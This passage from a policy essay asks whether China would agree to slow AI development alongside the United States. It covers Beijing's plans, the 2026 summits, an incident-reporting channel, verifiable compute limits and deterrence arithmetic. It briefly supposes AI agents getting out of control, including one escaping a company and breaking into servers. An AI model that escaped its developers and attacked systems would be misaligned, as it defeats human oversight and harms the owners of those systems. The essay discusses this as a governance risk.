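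The models also assume that every precaution slows a team down, but many of the rules that lawmakers have proposed would slow developers very little. If audits and incident reports took up 2% of American developers' research capacity and China did not slow down at all, an eight-month lead would last 400 months.

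## Would China slow down too?

Beijing says that it wants AI in most of China's workplaces and homes by 2030 and that AI must stay under human control. It has not publicly offered to develop AI more slowly, and Washington has not publicly asked it to. A general slowdown by both countries therefore looks unlikely soon. Narrower limits are more plausible, because the two governments share some fears and began to discuss them in 2026.

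### What Beijing says it wants

The State Council's AI Plus initiative, from August 2025, aims for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. In early December 2026 the industry ministry said that more than 30% of large industrial companies were using AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* (2026), a Bulgarian report. A factory that uses AI to spot faulty welds does not need a frontier model, so a limit on the most powerful models would not hinder this programme much.

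Xi Jinping set similar priorities at a Politburo study session in April 2025. He called for self-reliance, a focus on applications, and systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, is more combative. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. The new plan refers to winning "the strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition" and repeatedly calls for faster development and use of AI. Chorzempa sees striking similarities with the US AI Action Plan. Beijing's main goal may be economic, but a government that describes competition this way will not readily agree to slow down.

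### Does Beijing want general AI?

Some of China's plans go well beyond using AI in factories and hospitals. DeepSeek's founder wants to build human-level AI, and the Five-Year Plan says China will "explore" it. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that the plan also raises the possibility of "ultra-large" computing clusters, which factory software would hardly need. The industry ministry promises to support research into AI modelled on the human brain and into world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Beijing's city government has backed an institute for general AI since 2020.

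Johanna Costigan, writing in the same forum, calls official signals about general AI "tellingly sparse". Officials mostly direct companies towards upgrading industry and getting more out of limited compute.

These signs fit a government keeping its options open better than one racing to build general AI, since Beijing has still not concentrated the country's advanced chips in one project. China would still be reluctant to sign a treaty that gave up the option of building general AI, but it would have less to lose from a limit than a country that had staked its economy on building it first.

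### How Beijing answered the call for a slowdown

Chinese officials attacked Amodei's September essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, WYSO reported. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...". Stan points out that the ministry treated one executive's personal essay as White House policy. But Trump had rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed.

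The main Chinese objection was to the chip controls in Amodei's plan. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a US think tank, described the view from Beijing to NPR. She asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's compute.

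Other critics doubted the motives of American companies. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Ma Jihua, a telecom expert quoted by the Global Times, expected that "no company will actually slow down", because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going.

These replies are weak evidence that China would refuse a mutual slowdown. Amodei had no authority to offer one, and his essay combined the idea with measures that any Chinese government would oppose. But the critics made no counter-offer. A government eager to slow down could have said which limits it would accept if Washington dropped the chip controls.

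### What does "human control" mean?

Xi has publicly expressed more concern about AI than Trump has. At the September summit in Washington, Xi said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. In Shenzhen in November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

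China's technical guidance already describes loss of control over AI in detail, so Chinese officials do not need Americans to persuade them that it is possible.

"Control" has several meanings in Chinese policy. In the Five-Year Plan, "self-reliant, controllable" inputs for AI are chips and software that the United States cannot cut off. Control can also mean keeping chatbots from criticising the Communist Party. And someone can sincerely want humans to stay in control of AI without thinking that this requires slower progress. Most American officials who say they want human control believe that it does not.

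### From Beijing to Shenzhen

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Former US officials told Chow that such talks could show Washington how far China had progressed and where it was vulnerable (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). This gives even people who expect no agreement a reason to support the talks.

The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Before the leaders met in Washington later that month, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a way to warn each other about AI agents that get out of control and about cyberattacks by non-government groups, according to the news site Arab48.

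The AI talks run alongside trade talks, and the same officials handle both, so they could trade economic concessions for limits on AI. But a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the safety talks. At the September summit, the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months.

That summit produced a continuing dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The quoted passages do not limit what either country may build. Trump told reporters afterwards that he did not want to share more with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News.

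Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. Almost two months later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company on a Saturday night and started breaking into American servers, a warning within the hour could help the owners disconnect them. But the Chinese official would need to know whom to call and have permission to admit what had happened.

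Bessent described a wider agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. In an editorial two days later, China Daily accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports. The newspaper still favoured dialogue, with cooperation taking priority and competition kept within bounds. Washington issued its rule on rented chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

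### The understanding on military decisions

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He said no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. He also said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" in AI.

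VOA reports that the understanding is not in any written statement from the meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz. The report also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation were enough, a commander could sign off once and 10,000 drones could then choose their own targets.

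Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more operations, but each country would find it hard to check that the other was complying, because from outside, a missile that an officer approved looks the same as one that software launched. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

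Trump seemed more open to regulation after the trip. He said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). But he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That same week he had told the summit that the United States opposed all "globalist regulation" of AI, so it is hard to know what he would sign.

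### Did the November talks take place?

Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported that they had set it for the 27th and were using the trade negotiations to prepare for it. The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have been that round, because Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, still described the talks as due that month.

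It is unclear whether the round took place, and neither government appears to have published an outcome by 5 December. Officials may have met quietly, which would not be unusual, and the results could appear when Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December. The round may also have been postponed because Washington had just tightened its chip controls.

A simpler agreement between the US and China has already taken longer than the two governments expected. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that their officers have since met in Washington and Shanghai, but that progress on a memorandum to prevent accidents has been slow, partly because of disagreements within the US administration. The two militaries have decades of experience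 with ships and aircraft that come too close to each other, whereas an agreement to slow AI development would cover a technology that changes every few months and that private companies control.

### What could the two countries limit?

Two governments cannot simply promise to be "slower", because neither could tell whether the other had kept its promise. They would have to limit something that inspectors can measure:

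| Limit | What inspectors would check | How a country could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Large data centres, their chips and power use | Hide a data centre or use more efficient methods |
| Compute used for AI research | Number of chips and records of their work | Disguise research as work for customers |
| A wait before new models help with research | Company records and interviews with staff | Use the new model in secret |
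| Public release | Whether the model is available | Keep improving models in private |

Limits on public releases would be the easiest to check, but they would help least if the main danger is AI that escapes or improves itself inside a company. Having companies wait before using new models internally, as Amodei proposes for American developers, would address that danger more directly. But checking this would require giving Chinese inspectors access to Anthropic and OpenAI, and American inspectors access to DeepSeek. Either side could use such visits to steal technology.

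A limit on the size of training runs falls somewhere in between. The Chinese commerce ministry's draft export rule and Biden's 2023 order on AI safety both mention a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which suggests that both governments could work with that number. But a cap at that level would affect American developers sooner. The largest Chinese model had used about a fifth as many calculations by late October, so Chinese developers could grow fivefold before reaching the cap. The leading American developers, with about 16 times as much compute, would have to stop almost at once.

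If each side instead agreed to work at half its normal speed, the agreement would hurt China more. The American lead would still equal eight months of progress at normal speed, but Chinese developers would need 16 months instead of eight to reach today's best American models. Beijing could reasonably call that a plan to keep China behind. Any formula gives one side an advantage, so the two governments would probably have to combine an AI limit with something else, such as access to chips.

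### Could each side check the other?

Training a large model takes a lot of chips, which are hard to make and use a lot of power. With *N* Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations takes

*t* = 10<sup>26</sup> / (*N* × 10<sup>15</sup> × *u*) seconds

where *u* is the share of each chip's capacity that the developer manages to use. If *u* is 0.4, then 30,000 chips need about three months and 100,000 need about one. With 750 chips, the limit in the new US rule on rented compute, the run would take more than ten years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small data centres.

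But 30,000 chips may not be hard to hide. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre, and China has thousands of computing centres. They would amount to less than 5% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates companies had smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That estimate is very uncertain, so the United States does not know how many chips it would have to account for. China would have to declare chips that its companies obtained illegally, and Washington would have to promise not to punish those companies.

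A serious violation of an agreement to slow down would usually require a large project, because frontier models take a lot of compute and the amount is growing. Gigawatt-sized data centres are visible from space. Inspectors could also compare chip sales with the chips they found, check power bills and interview engineers. None of these methods is reliable alone, but a government would have to evade all of them to hide a big project for a year.

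Better training methods would slowly weaken a cap. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given result every year, after two years a developer could do with 10<sup>26</sup> calculations what takes four times as many today. The two countries would have to lower the cap regularly, and they would probably argue about how much.

Inspectors would not have to catch every violation immediately. If both countries agreed to work at half speed and China secretly returned to full speed, it would gain half a month on the United States every month. If American inspectors took six months to notice, the American lead would fall from eight months to five, and the United States could still respond. A secret American violation of the same length would widen the gap to 11 months, which China might find harder to tolerate because it is already behind.

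This margin disappears if AI makes research much faster. A country that secretly used AI to work at three times the normal speed would gain two and a half months every month on a rival that kept to half speed, and would close an eight-month gap in just over three months. The two governments therefore have more time to detect cheating now than they would after AI begins to automate most AI research. If they want a slowdown that depends on inspections, they should start building the inspection system well before they need it.

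### Why would either side keep its word?

Let *g* be what a government would gain by cheating successfully, *b* what it would lose if the other side caught it, and *d* the probability of being caught. Keeping the agreement is the better choice if

*d* > *g* / (*g* + *b*)

A severe penalty can make up for imperfect inspections. If a country would lose as much from being caught in a violation as it would gain from getting away with it, inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations to deter it. If the loss is three times the gain, a one-in-four chance of being caught is enough.

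If China violated an agreement, the most obvious penalty would be losing access to American compute, but China now has very little legal access to lose. Washington could create a penalty by first offering some access in return for limits. Renting out compute would work better than selling chips, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer within a day, while nobody can take back a chip already in China. Under the November rule, American officials could license some rentals for as long as China kept the agreement.

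The arrangement could give Washington a technological chokepoint over China, which Washington might like and Beijing would dislike. Lee says each country wants to prevent the other from gaining one. On 4 December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The same report says that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. The more Chinese developers can do with domestic chips, the less an American offer of compute would be worth. Those chips are currently scarce and weak, so Washington probably has more to offer now than it will in the 2030s.

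Washington would also need a reason to comply. China could threaten to cut off rare earth minerals, as it has done before, or to resume development, though the second threat is weaker while China is behind. American companies would resist a treaty that reduced their value just as several of them were raising money. The United States is therefore as likely as China to refuse.

### State control makes restraint easier and harder to prove

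If Xi told Chinese developers to slow down, they would find it difficult to refuse. His government decides which chatbots can go on sale and which foreign chips companies can buy. It has privately told leading developers not to take US capital without permission. Its crackdown on technology companies in the early 2020s showed that it will accept large losses to discipline an industry.

State funding adds only a little to this power, since state investors hold very few votes even in DeepSeek. Regulators and the Communist Party have much more influence than shareholders.

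Beijing's plans for computing could also make a limit easier to enforce. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says the Five-Year Plan is meant to move companies from their own scattered data centres to large public clouds. About 28% of Chinese computing is done in the cloud, against about 60% in the United States. If a few cloud companies and a national network ran most of China's advanced chips, officials could more easily see who was training a large model.

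But parts of the Chinese state would lose from a slowdown. Local officials want results before they move to their next job, and state funds want their shares to rise in value. Some large banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%, Triolo reports. A slowdown that delayed a start-up's stock market listing could also trigger its redemption clause and leave the founder with a debt that the government had caused. Beijing would have to tell companies to stop and also suspend such clauses or compensate people.

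The Five-Year Plan also promises "leading enterprises" greater autonomy to choose technical approaches in state-funded projects, according to Ben Murphy of CSET. Beijing could reverse that policy, but it would give up some of the innovation it expects to gain.

For other countries, the more serious problem is secrecy. The Chinese government can restrain a company with a private phone call and lift the restraint the same way. An American law would be public, companies could challenge it in court, and employees who saw a violation could go to the press. Chinese employees would take a much greater risk by doing so. The Chinese government may therefore be better able than the American government to keep a promise to slow down, but less able to show that it has kept it.

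### Reasons for doubt and for hope

A sceptic can accept that Chinese leaders sincerely fear losing control of AI and still doubt that China would slow down. If the United States slowed down alone, China would catch up and gain some of the safety benefits without giving up anything. It would do even better by promising to slow down and continuing in secret. American leaders know this, so they would demand intrusive inspections, which a secretive government would be likely to refuse. The record so far supports the sceptic. After three summits in 2026, the two countries have agreed to talk, report incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions, but none of these commitments requires developers to slow down.

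The hopeful case is that slowing down would serve China's own interests. If AI begins to automate AI research, the country with more compute, the United States, will probably gain the most. China could then fall permanently behind, and Beijing might expect the winner to use its advantage against China. A joint limit on automated research would protect China from that outcome. It would also leave Chinese companies free to put existing AI into factories, phones and hospitals, which is what Beijing says it mainly wants.

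That argument is strongest while Chinese leaders believe they would lose an all-out race. But they may expect Huawei to catch up, or think that cheap electricity and widespread use of AI will matter more than having the best model. Trump is confident that the United States is winning, so he sees little reason to accept a limit. A bargain might require both governments to worry about the same danger at the same time, perhaps after an incident that neither could blame on the other.

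The two countries could start with measures that need less trust. Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Both countries already test models, so each could describe its tests, agree on a few dangers to test for and publish the results. A shared test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons would give neither side much advantage. If one country broke such an agreement, the other could find out by testing the released model.

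### Is the fourth premise right?

The race argument's fourth premise, that China would not slow down in return, is probably right about a general slowdown in the next year or two. Beijing is promoting faster development, and nobody has built a system to check whether it is complying with an agreement. But Washington has not made a serious offer for Chinese leaders to accept or reject. The premise is less convincing for narrow limits, such as common tests or a ban on AI help with biological weapons, which China could accept without giving up much.

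An American government planning a slowdown now should therefore not count on China to slow down voluntarily. In the formula *L* − *w* + *c*, the part of *c* that depends on a promise from Beijing would be zero. Chinese developers might still lose time for other reasons. For example, the latest US chip restrictions have reportedly slowed some of their models already.
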